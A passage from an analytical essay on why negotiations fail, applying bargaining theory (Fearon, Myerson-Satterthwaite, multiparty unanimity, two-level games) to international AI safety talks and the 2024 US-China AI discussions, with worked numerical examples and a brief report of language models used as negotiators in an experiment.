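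The first buyer thinks the seller will go as low as $1,300. This estimate is outside the bargaining zone, because the seller will not accept less than $1,500. The seller refuses offers of $1,300 and then $1,400, and the buyer has to revise his estimate before he can buy the car.

The second buyer thinks the seller's limit is $1,700, which lies inside the zone. He offers $1,700, and the seller gladly accepts. He doesn't find out that $1,500 would have been enough. If the seller haggles a little first, he may become even more confident that he has reached her limit.

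Before bargaining, the two estimates average $1,500, the correct figure. Afterwards, the first buyer believes $1,500 and the second still believes $1,700, so the average is $1,600. A group of negotiators can therefore start out accurate on average and end up biased, without anyone reasoning badly from what they saw. Sellers likewise come to underestimate what buyers would have paid.

The first buyer learned from refusals because he could make another offer and took each refusal as information about the seller's limit. Delegations may be less able to do either. The UN's Global Dialogue meets once a year, and a government that turns down a bilateral proposal may not receive another for months. If a delegation thinks the other side refused because it is competitive, when it actually had a strong alternative to the deal, the delegation may never revise its estimate of what the other side would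 accept. The recruiters in Morris and colleagues' pilot study tended to make this mistake.

Laboratory exercises also make this kind of learning easier than it is in most real negotiations. Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022), in *Negotiation Impasses*, searched the instructions for more than 175 negotiation exercises and found 3,055 uses of words suggesting agreement and 232 suggesting deadlock. In one common exercise, the bargaining zone is at least fourteen times as wide, in percentage terms, as in ordinary car purchases, so a negotiator can start from a badly mistaken estimate and still find a deal. Real negotiations often fail. In the reviewers' own survey, 29% of people's most recent negotiations had ended without agreement, and in an analysis of 25 million eBay negotiations the figure was 55%. Studies of completed deals in exercises with wide bargaining zones will mostly find needless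 concessions, because they leave out the negotiators who asked for too much and got nothing.

Two experiments on confidence give some evidence about why deals fail. In *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021) had pairs bargain over a sum that depended on how well they had done at a task. Some did an easy task, which made them more confident that they had outperformed others, and some did a hard one. Bargaining failed more than three times as often after the easy task. In *Why Overconfidence Creates an Inefficient Equilibrium* (2021), the experimenters raised some negotiators' confidence in their own contribution to the outcome. Highly confident negotiators earned more than their partners but less money overall. Both experiments changed people's beliefs about themselves, not about the least the other side would accept. Misjudging that limit probably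 leads to failure in a similar way, since someone who thinks they deserve most of the money will tend to expect the other person to accept less.

Larrick and Wu advise negotiators to make more ambitious first offers. They accept that an extreme offer can put the other side off, but think the benefits outweigh that risk. This is reasonable advice for someone buying a car, who can raise the offer or go to another seller, but it suits State A less well. In the table above, A could save 3.2 points by no longer conceding too much, but would lose 18.2 if it asked for too much and the talks ended.

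### Choosing an offer when the other side's limit is uncertain

Negotiators rarely believe in a single figure. They usually have a range in mind, and a more generous offer is more likely to succeed but leaves them with less if it does. If a party can make only one offer, and cares only about its average result, it should choose the offer that maximises

chance of acceptance × (own value from the deal − own reservation value).

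Suppose the buyer who would pay up to $1,900 thinks the least the seller would accept is equally likely to be anywhere from $1,300 to $1,900. An offer of $1,600 has a one-in-two chance of saving him $300, so it is worth $150 on average. An offer of $1,500 has a one-in-three chance of saving him $400, and $1,700 has a two-in-three chance of saving him $200, so each is worth about $133. He should offer $1,600 even though he knows the seller is as likely to refuse as to accept, so a refusal would not show that he had misjudged anything.

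Now suppose that State A believes B's reservation value is equally likely to be anywhere between 30 and 60 points. Testing, support and alerts are at 1 as before, and A's reservation value is 55.

| Confidentiality | Points for B | Chance of acceptance, as A sees it | A's gain if B accepts | Chance × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 | 1/2 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 2/3 | 23 | 15.3 |
| 0.7 | 55 | 5/6 | 21 | 17.5 |
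| 0.8 | 60 | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 65 | 1 | 17 | 17 |

A's best offer is 0.8. Unlike the car buyer, A should concede until it feels certain that B will accept, because A loses only 0.4 points for each point B gains. If A offered more than 0.8, it would lose more points without, as far as it can tell, making B more likely to accept.

B needs at least 62 points, so it refuses A's offer of 60. A applied the rule correctly, but it loses the 19-point gain it expected because the top of its range for B's minimum was 2 points too low. Confidentiality of 0.84 would have met B's minimum and left A with a gain of 18.2 points.

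A's mistake was to rule out everything above 60. If it had extended its range to 65, the same rule would have led it to offer 0.9, and B would have accepted. A would have received 2 points less than under the deal it hoped for. When a party loses this little by conceding, a delegation that is unsure how far to trust its estimate does better to widen the range than to look for a more exact figure within it.

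### Why asking does not settle the question

A could ask B how much it needs. Suppose A will believe the answer. If B needs 62 and says so, A offers confidentiality of 0.84 and B gets 62, which leaves it no better off than without a deal. If B says 70, A offers full confidentiality, since A would still come out 15 points ahead, and B gets 70. B would therefore want to say 70 whether it needed 40, 62 or 70, so A learns nothing from the answer. The problem is worse for a B that does need 70, because a B that needs less could copy anything it says.

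Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made this problem central to the study of conflict between states. He asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. If one state has an 80% chance of winning a disputed territory, and fighting would bring each side losses equal to a tenth of the territory's value, then war is worth 0.7 of the territory to the stronger state and 0.1 to the weaker. Both would prefer any division that gives the stronger state between 0.7 and 0.9 to war. The value of war to each side sets the least it would accept, just as the value of failed talks does in the example.

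Fearon found two reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach such a settlement. First, each state has private information about its capabilities and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent them. A state that convinces its rival that it is strong and willing to fight gets a better settlement, so every state has reason to claim this and none can rely on the others' claims. Second, states may be unable to commit credibly to keeping an agreement that both prefer.

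Claims about reservation values are more believable when faking them would hurt the party making them. A delegation that walks out of a session or holds up a text it wants gives some evidence that it can do without a deal, but these tactics cause some of the delay and failed sessions that the parties hoped to avoid. In talks on AI standards, a government's reservation value depends partly on what its own testers can already find out about foreign models, and a company's on how much a rival could learn from its test results. Either might also have to reveal the information it wants to protect to show why it needs so much.

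A counterpart's behaviour after a refusal is ambiguous evidence of the least it would accept. In theory, a seller who doesn't know how much buyers value an object should consider whether they have an alternative. If they have none, eager buyers accept early, so those who keep refusing are likely to value the object less. If buyers can leave for something better, the least interested do so, and those who stay are likely to value it more. *Positive and Negative Selection in Bargaining* (Chang, Kim and Lim, 2026) tested both situations in a laboratory. Theory predicts that sellers do much better when buyers have an outside option, but in the experiment they did worse. A government that keeps talking after rejecting a draft could therefore be desperate for a deal or in no hurry, and its counterparts cannot rely on standard theory to predict how real people will behave in either case.

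Fearon's argument is more useful for explaining why deals can fail than for identifying which ones will. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that his conditions are necessary for conflict but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Rivals nearly always have private information and reasons to bluff, yet they usually settle. Likewise, evidence that each side in failed AI talks had something to hide is not enough to establish that this caused the failure.

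Commitment may also be the larger obstacle with AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of Fearon's reasons to states racing to build an AI far more capable than humans, and puts more weight on the inability to make binding promises. The paper is about pre-emptive war, and most safety standards have much lower stakes. But a government that refuses a testing agreement because it expects a rival to cheat will not change its mind if it gets a better estimate of what the rival would accept.

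### Deals that fail when nobody is mistaken

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in general no procedure can completely overcome people's unwillingness to reveal their limits, even one that has both sides report them in confidence to a trusted broker.

They considered one seller, one buyer and one object. Each knows what the object is worth to them. Neither knows the other's value, but both know the odds of each possible value, and the two values are independent. A trade is worthwhile whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does. Myerson and Satterthwaite asked for a procedure that completes every worthwhile trade and no others, under three conditions:

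- Neither party expects to be worse off for taking part.
- Nobody outside puts in money.
- Each party does what is best for itself, given what it expects of the other.

There are endless ways to bargain, so Myerson and Satterthwaite could not check each one. They instead used a result called the revelation principle. For any bargaining procedure, a broker could ask both sides for their values in confidence, work out how people with those values would have bargained, and impose the result. Neither side would gain by lying, because the broker would then bargain for it as if it had different values. So if no procedure that gives both sides a reason to be honest can complete every worthwhile trade, no procedure can.

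The theorem holds whenever the two ranges of values overlap and every value within them is possible. This is because each party needs a reason to be honest. A seller who would accept very little could pretend to need more, so the procedure must leave her at least as much as she would get by pretending, and the same goes for the buyer. Economists call these payments information rents. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* explains that the gains from trade are too small to cover both parties' rents.

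Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out the case where the buyer's and seller's values for an object are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The buyer values the object more than the seller half the time, and completing all of these trades would produce an average gain of 1/6. But to give both parties reason to report their values honestly, each would need to gain 1/6 on average, or 1/3 between them. An outsider would have to supply the missing 1/6.

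Without a subsidy, even the best procedure completes a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

| | All worthwhile trades | Best feasible procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's value minus seller's value | more than 0 | at least 1/4 |
| Chance of a trade | 1/2 | 9/32 |
| Average gain | 1/6 | 9/64 |

The 9/32 is the area of a triangle with two sides of 3/4, which contains all the pairs of values far enough apart for a trade to happen. About 44% of the worthwhile trades (7 in 16) are lost. These trades have the least to gain, so the share of value lost is smaller. The two sides still get 84.375% of the possible gain, according to *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* (Schottmüller, 2023).

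A simple game reaches this limit. A buyer and a seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer. If both write their true values, they trade at 0.5 and each gains 0.1. But a seller who expected the buyer to be honest would do best to write 0.6, because a higher figure raises the price if the trade still goes through. The buyer has a similar reason to write a low figure. When each allows for the other's exaggeration, a seller with value s writes ⅔s + ¼ and a buyer with value b writes ⅔b + 1/12. Here the seller writes about 0.52 and the buyer about 0.48, so they don't trade, even though both would have gained.

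Neither party has a false belief. Both know the odds exactly and choose their best response to each other, so training them out of the fixed-pie belief or the small-pie bias would not keep the deal from failing. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* points out that both could do better if each could rely on the other to be honest, but neither has reason to be honest first.

The 84% is also a maximum. Schottmüller notes that the same midpoint game has other stable patterns of play, in which the parties' gains can be anything from 84% down to nothing. In an online experiment on drug prices, reported in *The impact of reimbursement negotiations on cost and availability of new pharmaceuticals*, people playing regulators made offers below their own limits and those playing sellers made offers above theirs. In one group, the average offers were compatible in only one round out of five,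 although the two sides' limits showed no such gap.

The theorem has exceptions, and some could matter in practice. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, every worthwhile trade happens at a fixed price of 2 that either side may decline. Parties that know less about their own interests can also do better. Schottmüller considers a buyer who knows only whether the object is worth more than 1/3 to him, and a seller who knows only whether it is worth more than 2/3 to her. They obtain 88.9% of the possible gain with a fixed price of 1/2, because people with less private information need less incentive to be honest, and 97.5% with the best arrangement he found. This gives some support to agreeing on general terms for incident alerts, for example, before each government has worked out exactly how much every threshold would burden it, though governments may be unwilling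 to commit themselves on so little information.

Talks on AI standards differ from the sale of a single object in ways that could make the loss smaller or larger. Governments bargain over several issues at once, which gives them more ways to find out what others value, but many parties may have to consent, which tends to make the problem worse. The theorem also assumes that parties can settle their differences in money, which governments cannot easily do. The figures of 9/32 and 84% come from one case, in which values are evenly spread, and do not predict how often such talks will fail. The theorem does mean that two delegations may still fail to agree when their beliefs about the odds are accurate and there is a bargaining zone between them.

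## How the number of parties changes the problem

Each additional party gives every negotiator one more set of preferences to guess. Two parties hold two beliefs about any issue, since each has a view of what the issue is worth to the other. With n parties, each holds one belief about each of the n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1) beliefs per issue. That is 6 for the three parties in the invented example, 90 for ten, and 37,056 for the 193 members of the UN General Assembly.

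Not all of the parties' beliefs about each other's preferences have to be true. State A can write a good draft without knowing whether State B understands Coalition C. But if every party must accept the draft, State A has to be right about the preferences of all of them.

### The chance that everyone consents

Suppose a proposer offers a draft that it expects every counterpart to accept, and has a 90% chance of being right about each one. If the judgements are independent, the chance that all of them accept is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of counterparts.

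| Counterparts | Chance that all accept | Chance of passing an ISO/IEC ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 73% |
| 10 | 35% | 93% |
| 27 | 6% | 99% |

The last column treats each counterpart as one voter under the ISO/IEC thresholds (two-thirds in favour, at most a quarter against). With three voters, the draft fails if the proposer misjudges one of them, while with 27 it still passes if the proposer misjudges six. Adding parties therefore hurts a proposer who needs unanimity but helps one who needs only a large majority and is usually right. The proposer would have to be right about each of 27 counterparts 99.6% of the time to have a 90% chance of unanimity.

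Independence between errors is a strong assumption. A proposer who underestimates how much disclosure burdens a developer will probably misjudge every country that has developers, and allied governments often decide together. If the proposer has a 90% chance of judging each of ten countries correctly, the chance of full consent is 35% when the errors are independent, but 90% when they always occur together. Errors can also be negatively correlated, because changing a text to suit one country may make it less acceptable to another. If the proposer were wrong about each of the ten countries 10% of the time, but never about two at once, exactly one country would always refuse.

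The calculation also allows only one attempt, whereas a real proposer can revise the draft after a refusal or leave each party a margin from the start. But some governments will sign only if a rival does, so one refusal can cause others.

The EU now has 27 member states, and certain decisions require all of them to agree. Miettinen and Vanberg quote a European Commission complaint from January 2019 that the unanimity rule had blocked key proposals on growth, competitiveness and tax fairness for years. Some governments may have preferred no deal, so the blocked proposals are not evidence that anyone misjudged what those governments wanted.

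### Why large groups fail even without mistaken beliefs

Better estimates would raise the 90%, but they would not remove the difficulty that Myerson and Satterthwaite found between one buyer and one seller. The two lose some worthwhile trades because each has reason to misstate its limit. In large groups, the loss can be almost total. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) considers a group that must decide yes or no and can act only if every member agrees. Members can compensate each other with money. Each knows privately how much a yes would help or hurt it, and cannot infer anyone else's value from its own. Under very mild conditions, when yes is the better decision, the probability that the group chooses it approaches zero as the group grows. Mailath and Postlewaite also give an example in which this happens even though everyone knows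 that yes is the better decision.

Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, explain the intuition. If those who gain from a change must compensate those who lose, gainers have reason to understate their gains and losers to exaggerate their losses. The fear that a false report will stop the change restrains them. In a large group, one report hardly ever decides the outcome, so they have little reason to fear this.

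Suppose some countries are considering building a shared laboratory for testing AI models, at a cost of $2 million per country. The laboratory is worth either $1 million or $5 million to each country, with equal odds, and only that country knows which. The average value is $3 million, so a large group should almost always build it. But each country has a veto, so the organiser cannot charge any country more than the laboratory is worth to it.

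The organiser might decide to build if at least m countries report the higher value. If exactly m do, any one of them would lose the laboratory by falsely reporting $1 million, so the organiser can charge each of them $5 million. If more than m do, any one of them could have reported $1 million and still had the laboratory, so the organiser can charge each only $1 million and collects half the cost. It has to cover these shortfalls with the surpluses it makes when exactly m countries report the higher value, which happens less often as the group grows. With 100 countries, the probability that exactly m report the higher value is at most 8%, whatever m is.

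The next table compares how often the laboratory would be worth building with how often it could be built under the best possible procedure, if the budget had to balance only on average.

| Countries | Worth building | Best possible procedure builds it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 71% |
| 10 | 95% | 49% |
| 27 | almost 100% | 24% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 2% |

The numbers depend on the invented values, but they illustrate how the theorem's effect varies with group size. The chance of agreement approaches zero only in very large groups, and the loss is much smaller in a group of three.

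An organiser who doesn't know the odds and plans for the worst cases faces a similar problem. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (Kambhampati, 2026) studies a profit-maximising firm of this kind that supplies a shared good at a fixed cost per person. In large groups, the firm has an appreciable chance of supplying the good only when nearly everyone values it highly.

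Whether parties understate or overstate what they want depends on what happens without an agreement, according to *Mechanism Design by a Politician* (2024). All of them have reason to understate the value of a shared good if they would otherwise get very little of it, and to overstate its value if they would otherwise get a great deal. In between, some have reason to understate it and others to overstate it. A country that already has strict testing rules might therefore exaggerate how much they matter to it, to get more in return for relaxing them.

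Lehrer and Neeman give American oil fields as a real example. Several landowners may have wells above the same reservoir, and it was generally agreed that running each field as a single unit was more efficient. Oil was discovered in the United States in 1859, yet as late as 1975 up to 60% of fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were still not fully combined. This fits the theory, which predicts that agreement is hardest to reach when there are many parties and much uncertainty about what each stands to gain, but there could be other causes, such as the difficulty of negotiating with so many owners.

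### Ways to avoid the failure

The theorem depends on its assumptions, and economists have looked for agreements that remain possible without them.

Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem assumes that the cost of the project grows in proportion to the number of people, as Xi and Xie (2021) point out in *Strength in Numbers*. If the cost stays fixed, the difficulty disappears in large groups. Xi and Xie found that the most an organiser can collect grows with the square root of the group's size, so a group four times as large can pay only twice as much. Projects become feasible as numbers rise if their costs grow more slowly than that, but not if their costs grow faster. Writing a standard probably costs little more for eighty countries than for twenty, but helping each of them to apply it could cost four times as much. The difficulty is therefore greater for the technical support in an AI agreement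 than for its text.

Another assumption is that preferences are independent. In *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, Pesendorfer (1998) studied residents who want compensation for a polluting plant and must all agree to it. Their costs are correlated because, for example, everyone has heard the same scientific findings. An organiser who has everyone else's report can then predict the last resident's costs better than any resident could predict a neighbour's. The organiser can promise high-cost residents a large payment that they receive only if everyone reports high costs. A resident with low costs thinks this very unlikely, so has little reason to exaggerate. In large groups, this makes the efficient decision possible even though each resident keeps a veto.

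Governments would probably find such a scheme unacceptable. A country with high costs would usually get no compensation but would have a small chance of an enormous payment, which somebody would have to guarantee. The correlation also has to extend across the whole group. Lehrer and Neeman found that bargaining still fails if each party's preferences resemble only its neighbours', provided the procedure treats everyone alike. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, objects that designing such schemes takes detailed knowledge of what each party believes about the others, which an organiser is very unlikely to have. Nobody knows those beliefs in AI talks.

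Pesendorfer's organiser also has to balance its budget only on average, so it can borrow in bad cases and repay in good ones. This helps when preferences are correlated but is not enough by itself. Lehrer and Neeman allowed the same flexibility and still found that bargaining failed. The laboratory table also allows it.

A more practical approach is for the parties to agree on a procedure before they learn their own stakes. Hellwig describes one that makes the efficient decision and covers its costs exactly, but the budget no longer balances if the parties can withdraw after learning their stakes. Governments could therefore gain by agreeing on how to share the costs of future testing before they know which of them will have frontier developers. But those that later found the agreement a bad deal would still have to keep it, and it is hard to make sovereign states do that.

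Exclusion gives parties a reason to be honest without requiring such a commitment. *Robust Private Supply of a Public Good* (2022) considers goods to which a supplier can restrict each person's access. If only countries that paid could use the laboratory, a country that understated how much it valued it would risk losing access, however large the group. If the total cost fell when fewer countries joined, a fee of $2 million would be enough. Countries that valued the laboratory at $5 million would join, and the others would rightly stay out. If the total cost stayed the same, the organiser would have to charge the half that joined about $4 million each, and the other half would miss a benefit that would have cost nothing extra to provide.

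Whether governments can exclude non-members from the benefits of an agreement depends on the issue. They can withhold test results, computing power and incident alerts. But if a testing agreement stops the release of a dangerous model, every country is safer, whether or not it joined.

### Majority rule and coalitions

Without a unanimity rule, no single country can block a decision, but each vote counts equally, however much the country cares about the outcome. Suppose 27 countries vote on the laboratory and share the cost equally. Those that value it at $5 million gain $3 million each, and the others lose $1 million each. A simple majority votes to build it half the time, compared with 24% for the best procedure with vetoes and payments. But if the rule requires two-thirds in favour, the proposal passes only 6% of the time. With three countries, a simple majority also votes to build it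 half the time, which is worse than the 71% under the best procedure with vetoes. Majority rule therefore helps most in large groups, and only if the threshold is low enough.

Vetoes also change how people negotiate. In Miller and Vanberg's experiment in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, individuals were more likely to reject offers under unanimity than under majority rule. This caused more delay than the need for extra votes alone would have, because each vote was also harder to get. Piazolo and Vanberg (2025), in *Legislative bargaining with private information*, offer an explanation. In their model, one proposer faces two others, neither of whom reveals what it would get without a deal. Under unanimity, the proposer needs both of their votes, so each benefits from seeming hard to satisfy. Under majority rule, a party that seems hard to satisfy may be passed over in favor of the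 other. Disagreement and delay are therefore more likely under unanimity in all but a few special cases.

Majority rule has its own drawback, as the invented example shows. If any two of the three parties could adopt a standard that also bound the third, each pair would do best by setting the third party's most important issue at 0 and everything else at 1.

| Agreement | State A | State B | Coalition C | Joint gain |
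|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three (all issues at 1) | 70 | 70 | 70 | 210 |
| A and B (no technical support) | 80 | 80 | 20 | 180 |
| A and C (no confidentiality) | 90 | 20 | 90 | 200 |
| B and C (no testing) | 20 | 90 | 80 | 190 |

Every pair gains at the third party's expense, and joint gain falls in every case. A and C are each other's best partners, so B is most at risk.

Coalitions also make new kinds of mistaken belief possible. B might refuse the three-party deal because it expects 90 points from a deal with C, without knowing that C prefers a deal with A. If A and C then made a deal without B, B would end up with 20 points. To avoid this, B has to know both what C wants and what A is offering C. The deal between A and C is not secure either. B could offer C an agreement with no testing, confidentiality at 0.25, and full support and alerts, which would give C 95 points and B 52.5. B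 would get less than the 62 points it would have if there were no agreement at all, but far more than 20. A would then have reason to make a counteroffer.

The same trade-off appears when AI systems negotiate. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, represent three groups in 12 games with conflicting interests, each played in two versions. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and each made one group worse off. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited everyone.

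Another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, played 60 further games under unanimity. The group that stood to lose always asked for a plan that would benefit everyone. The proposer could see all the payoffs but offered such a plan only six times. When it could also see how many groups would gain from each plan, it offered one 31 times, about as often as if it had chosen at random. Hidden preferences cannot explain these failures, because the proposer had the information and did not use it. Telling a negotiator what others want may therefore not be enough to produce a draft that everyone can accept. The games did not test whether human negotiators would neglect the information as often.

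### Experiments with two, three and four parties

The fixed-pie belief is harder to sustain with several counterparts. If State A thinks that B and C both want the exact opposite of what it wants, it must also think that B and C agree with each other about everything, so any sign that they disagree is evidence against the belief. But A also has more to remember and less time to question each party, which could make the belief stronger.

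Two sets of experiments reached opposite conclusions. In *The “fixed” pie perception and strategy in dyadic versus multiparty negotiations*, Kern, Brett and colleagues (2020) found in three studies that fixed-pie beliefs were weaker in multiparty negotiations than in two-party ones. The multiparty negotiators also did more to look for joint gains, and their agreements were as efficient as those of the pairs. According to Montgomery's Carnegie Mellon University summary, *Research* (2020), the first study compared pairs with groups of three who met face to face. The researchers measured beliefs after the participants had prepared but before they negotiated. The other two studies tested whether cues in the first had produced the difference in beliefs, and found the same difference.

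*Is bigger better?* (Traavik, 2011) compared pairs with groups of four in a role play with 182 participants. The groups shared more information about their priorities, but they had stronger fixed-pie beliefs than the pairs and did worse, both economically and in how they felt about the outcome. A doctoral thesis, *Group negotiation* (1997), also found that pairs did better than groups of four, in a study of 178 students in Norway. The two studies are similar enough in size and design that they may describe the same experiment, so they should not count as independent results.

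The number of parties may account for some of the disagreement. Going from three parties to four doubles the number of beliefs per issue, from 6 to 12, and people may be able to keep track of two counterparts but not three. That would also explain how Traavik's groups could share more about their priorities but understand less. However, each team compared pairs with only one larger group size, and the teams used different tasks, so the effect of the number of parties can't be separated from other differences between the studies.

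The timing of the measurements could also matter. Kern and colleagues measured people's beliefs before they negotiated. If Traavik's participants filled in their questionnaire after bargaining, a frustrating discussion could have convinced them that their interests were opposed. Both results could then be correct, because multiparty negotiators might start with a more open mind and become less open-minded during the talks.

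The two teams also judged agreements differently. Kern and colleagues report Pareto efficiency, which means that no party could do better without another doing worse. A Pareto-efficient agreement can still have a low joint gain. If State A got its way on every issue in the invented example, any change that helped B or C would hurt A, so the agreement would be Pareto efficient. But the joint gain would be 170 points, compared with 210 when all four issues are at 1. Groups could therefore match pairs on efficiency but do worse on a measure closer to total earnings.

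The exercises may also have used different decision rules, which could make their results differ even if people's beliefs were the same. A group that needs everyone's consent has to learn what its least satisfied member wants, while a group that decides by majority can ignore that person. An experiment could settle the matter by giving pairs, threes and fours the same task and decision rule, and measuring their beliefs before and after they negotiate.

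The link between accurate beliefs and good agreements may be weaker in groups. In the Norwegian thesis, a problem-solving approach helped groups of four, but accuracy about others' interests had no significant relation to outcomes once other parts of the process were held constant. Schei (2008) found that groups made up entirely of cooperative people were the most satisfied with their negotiations, but groups made up entirely of individualists achieved the highest joint gains. Delegations may therefore be pleased with a multilateral session even if they missed beneficial trades.

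### When a delegation needs approval at home

Most delegations also have to satisfy people outside the room, such as ministers, legislators and the companies that a standard would bind. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) as a game on two levels. Delegations bargain with each other at one level and seek approval at home at the other. Putnam called the set of agreements that could win this approval a party's win-set. Two delegations can make a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

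Domestic politics helps set a delegation's reservation value. A delegation may get better terms if it can credibly say that its legislature would reject anything less. But a strict legislature also makes a deal less likely, and the possibility of better terms gives delegations with lenient legislatures a reason to pretend that theirs are strict.

A delegation may not know its own limit either. Keisuke Iida extended Putnam's analysis to this kind of uncertainty in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (1993). Suppose State B's delegation believes it needs 62 points, but its legislature's true minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 75. Setting all four issues at 1 would give B 70 points. Its delegation would sign, but the legislature would reject the agreement one time in three. State A could not avoid this by questioning B's delegation more skilfully, because the delegation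 does not know the legislature's minimum.

A could make ratification certain by lowering testing to 0.75, which would give B 75 points. But A's score would fall from 70 to 57.5, only 2.5 points above its reservation value. A has a higher expected score if it keeps testing at 1 and accepts the risk that ratification fails, since a two-in-three chance of gaining 15 points gives an expected gain of 10.

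These risks accumulate as the number of countries grows. If three delegations each have a 90% chance of signing, their three legislatures each have a 90% chance of approving the signed text, and all six decisions are independent, the agreement has a 53% chance of taking effect. Delegations can improve these odds by consulting their legislatures during the talks, though a legislature may not know what it would accept until it sees a final text.

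## What the record of AI safety talks shows

Outside a laboratory, nobody can check negotiators' beliefs about a counterpart's preferences against what the counterpart actually wants, but participants' recollections, official statements and policy documents offer some clues. Better information should weaken a mistaken belief but not a real conflict of interest. If a party exaggerates or hides what it wants in order to get better terms, its public demands should differ from what it accepts in private. Many events fit more than one of these explanations.

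### The 2024 talks in Switzerland

American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI. Xi Jinping and his foreign minister had seemed to want an emergency channel for AI when the two governments talked near San Francisco a year earlier, and the large American delegation arrived with high hopes. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about AI escaping human control as academic and soon turned the conversation to US export controls. The two former officials who discuss the episode by name, Jake Sullivan and Daniel Remler, both served under President Biden, so this account may largely reflect the American view.

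The Americans may have misjudged China's priorities. They had heard Chinese leaders support an emergency channel, and perhaps inferred that loss of control was a high priority for Beijing. This fits the view of Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, that the Chinese were less convinced than the Americans that extremely powerful AI was coming, and so found warnings about it abstract.

The Chinese may have been mistaken too. Sullivan said that they naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability as a "trap". If the Americans sincerely feared runaway AI, the Chinese were wrong to treat that fear as a pretext. But they had grounds for suspicion. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) note in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* that US controls on semiconductor exports began under President Trump in 2020 and that Biden's Commerce Department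 expanded them four times. The US may have both feared an accident and wanted to hold back a rival, in which case the Chinese were partly right.

Alternatively, the Chinese delegation may have cared more about runaway AI than it admitted. A party can gain by hiding a shared interest. In the invented example, States A and B each gain 20 points from full incident alerts. If B convinces A that alerts would leave it 20 points worse off, A might offer to raise confidentiality by 0.4 in return. B then gets a further 20 points for agreeing to something it wanted anyway. A loses only 8 points from the concession, so it also thinks it has done well. The pretence fails if A concludes that B has no interest in alerts and drops the subject.

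In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Their interests therefore overlapped on at least this issue, whatever either side had thought after the talks in Switzerland. The agreement doesn't show whether one side had corrected a mistaken belief since those talks or China had been holding out for better terms. The dispute over chips, by contrast, has continued through a change of American president and several rounds of talks, as we would expect if the two countries' interests really conflict.

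### Whether China is racing toward the same goal

American views on negotiating with China depend heavily on what Americans think China is trying to build. The leading US companies are competing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Many in the industry expect the first AGI to improve itself and outpace all competitors. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that there was almost no support among US policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw a winner-take-all race.

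If both countries were in such a race, the fixed-pie belief would be close to correct. Scott Kennedy, who works at the same centre, thinks China sees several races and cares most about spreading AI through manufacturing, robotics and the rest of its economy. If he is right, the two countries want partly different things and have more to trade.

Kennedy's side can cite what Beijing tells its companies to do and how China has concentrated computing power on particular applications. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace adds that Chinese companies have far less money. In May 2026, he put the stock market value of leading Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion each, compared with nearly $800 billion for OpenAI.

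Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks in Switzerland, doubts that China is uninterested in AGI or unaware of its risks. He does not think China chose to fall behind. The heads of top Chinese laboratories have complained openly about their lack of computing power, and some have said they may never catch up. Sheehan also said that some Americans suspect China's talk of applications is a cover for a secret AGI programme, though he offered no evidence that one exists.

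Low spending does not show whether a company wants AGI, because a company that does not want it and one that cannot afford it may spend the same amount. Sheehan's figures are therefore as consistent with Remler's view as with Kennedy's. What companies do when they find a way around their limits is more informative. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press story, reports that Chinese companies rented advanced American chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train increasingly capable models. This suggests that they wanted more computing power for training than they could get at home. It is weaker evidence about the government's aims, and a company might want a more capable model for ordinary commercial uses.

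China's low orders for American chips do not clearly point the other way. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, said in November that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips that the United States allows it to buy. He attributed this to Chinese efforts to develop competing chips, according to Mint. A country that wants to be self-sufficient might turn down foreign chips whatever it plans to build.

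The uncertainty makes Chinese statements hard to interpret. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern of Beijing obtaining concessions by saying it is behind. Officials in Washington now think this happened when China joined the World Trade Organization and in cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration. China may therefore be feigning weakness, but it would also make these claims if it really were behind.

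If American officials overestimate China's interest in AGI, they may reject limits that China would have accepted in return for little. If they underestimate it, they may sign limits that restrain only American companies. Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg reports in the Korea Times column *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* that Sheehan expects each government to "assume the worst" about the other if neither can see what the other is doing about safety.

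### Three summits in 2026

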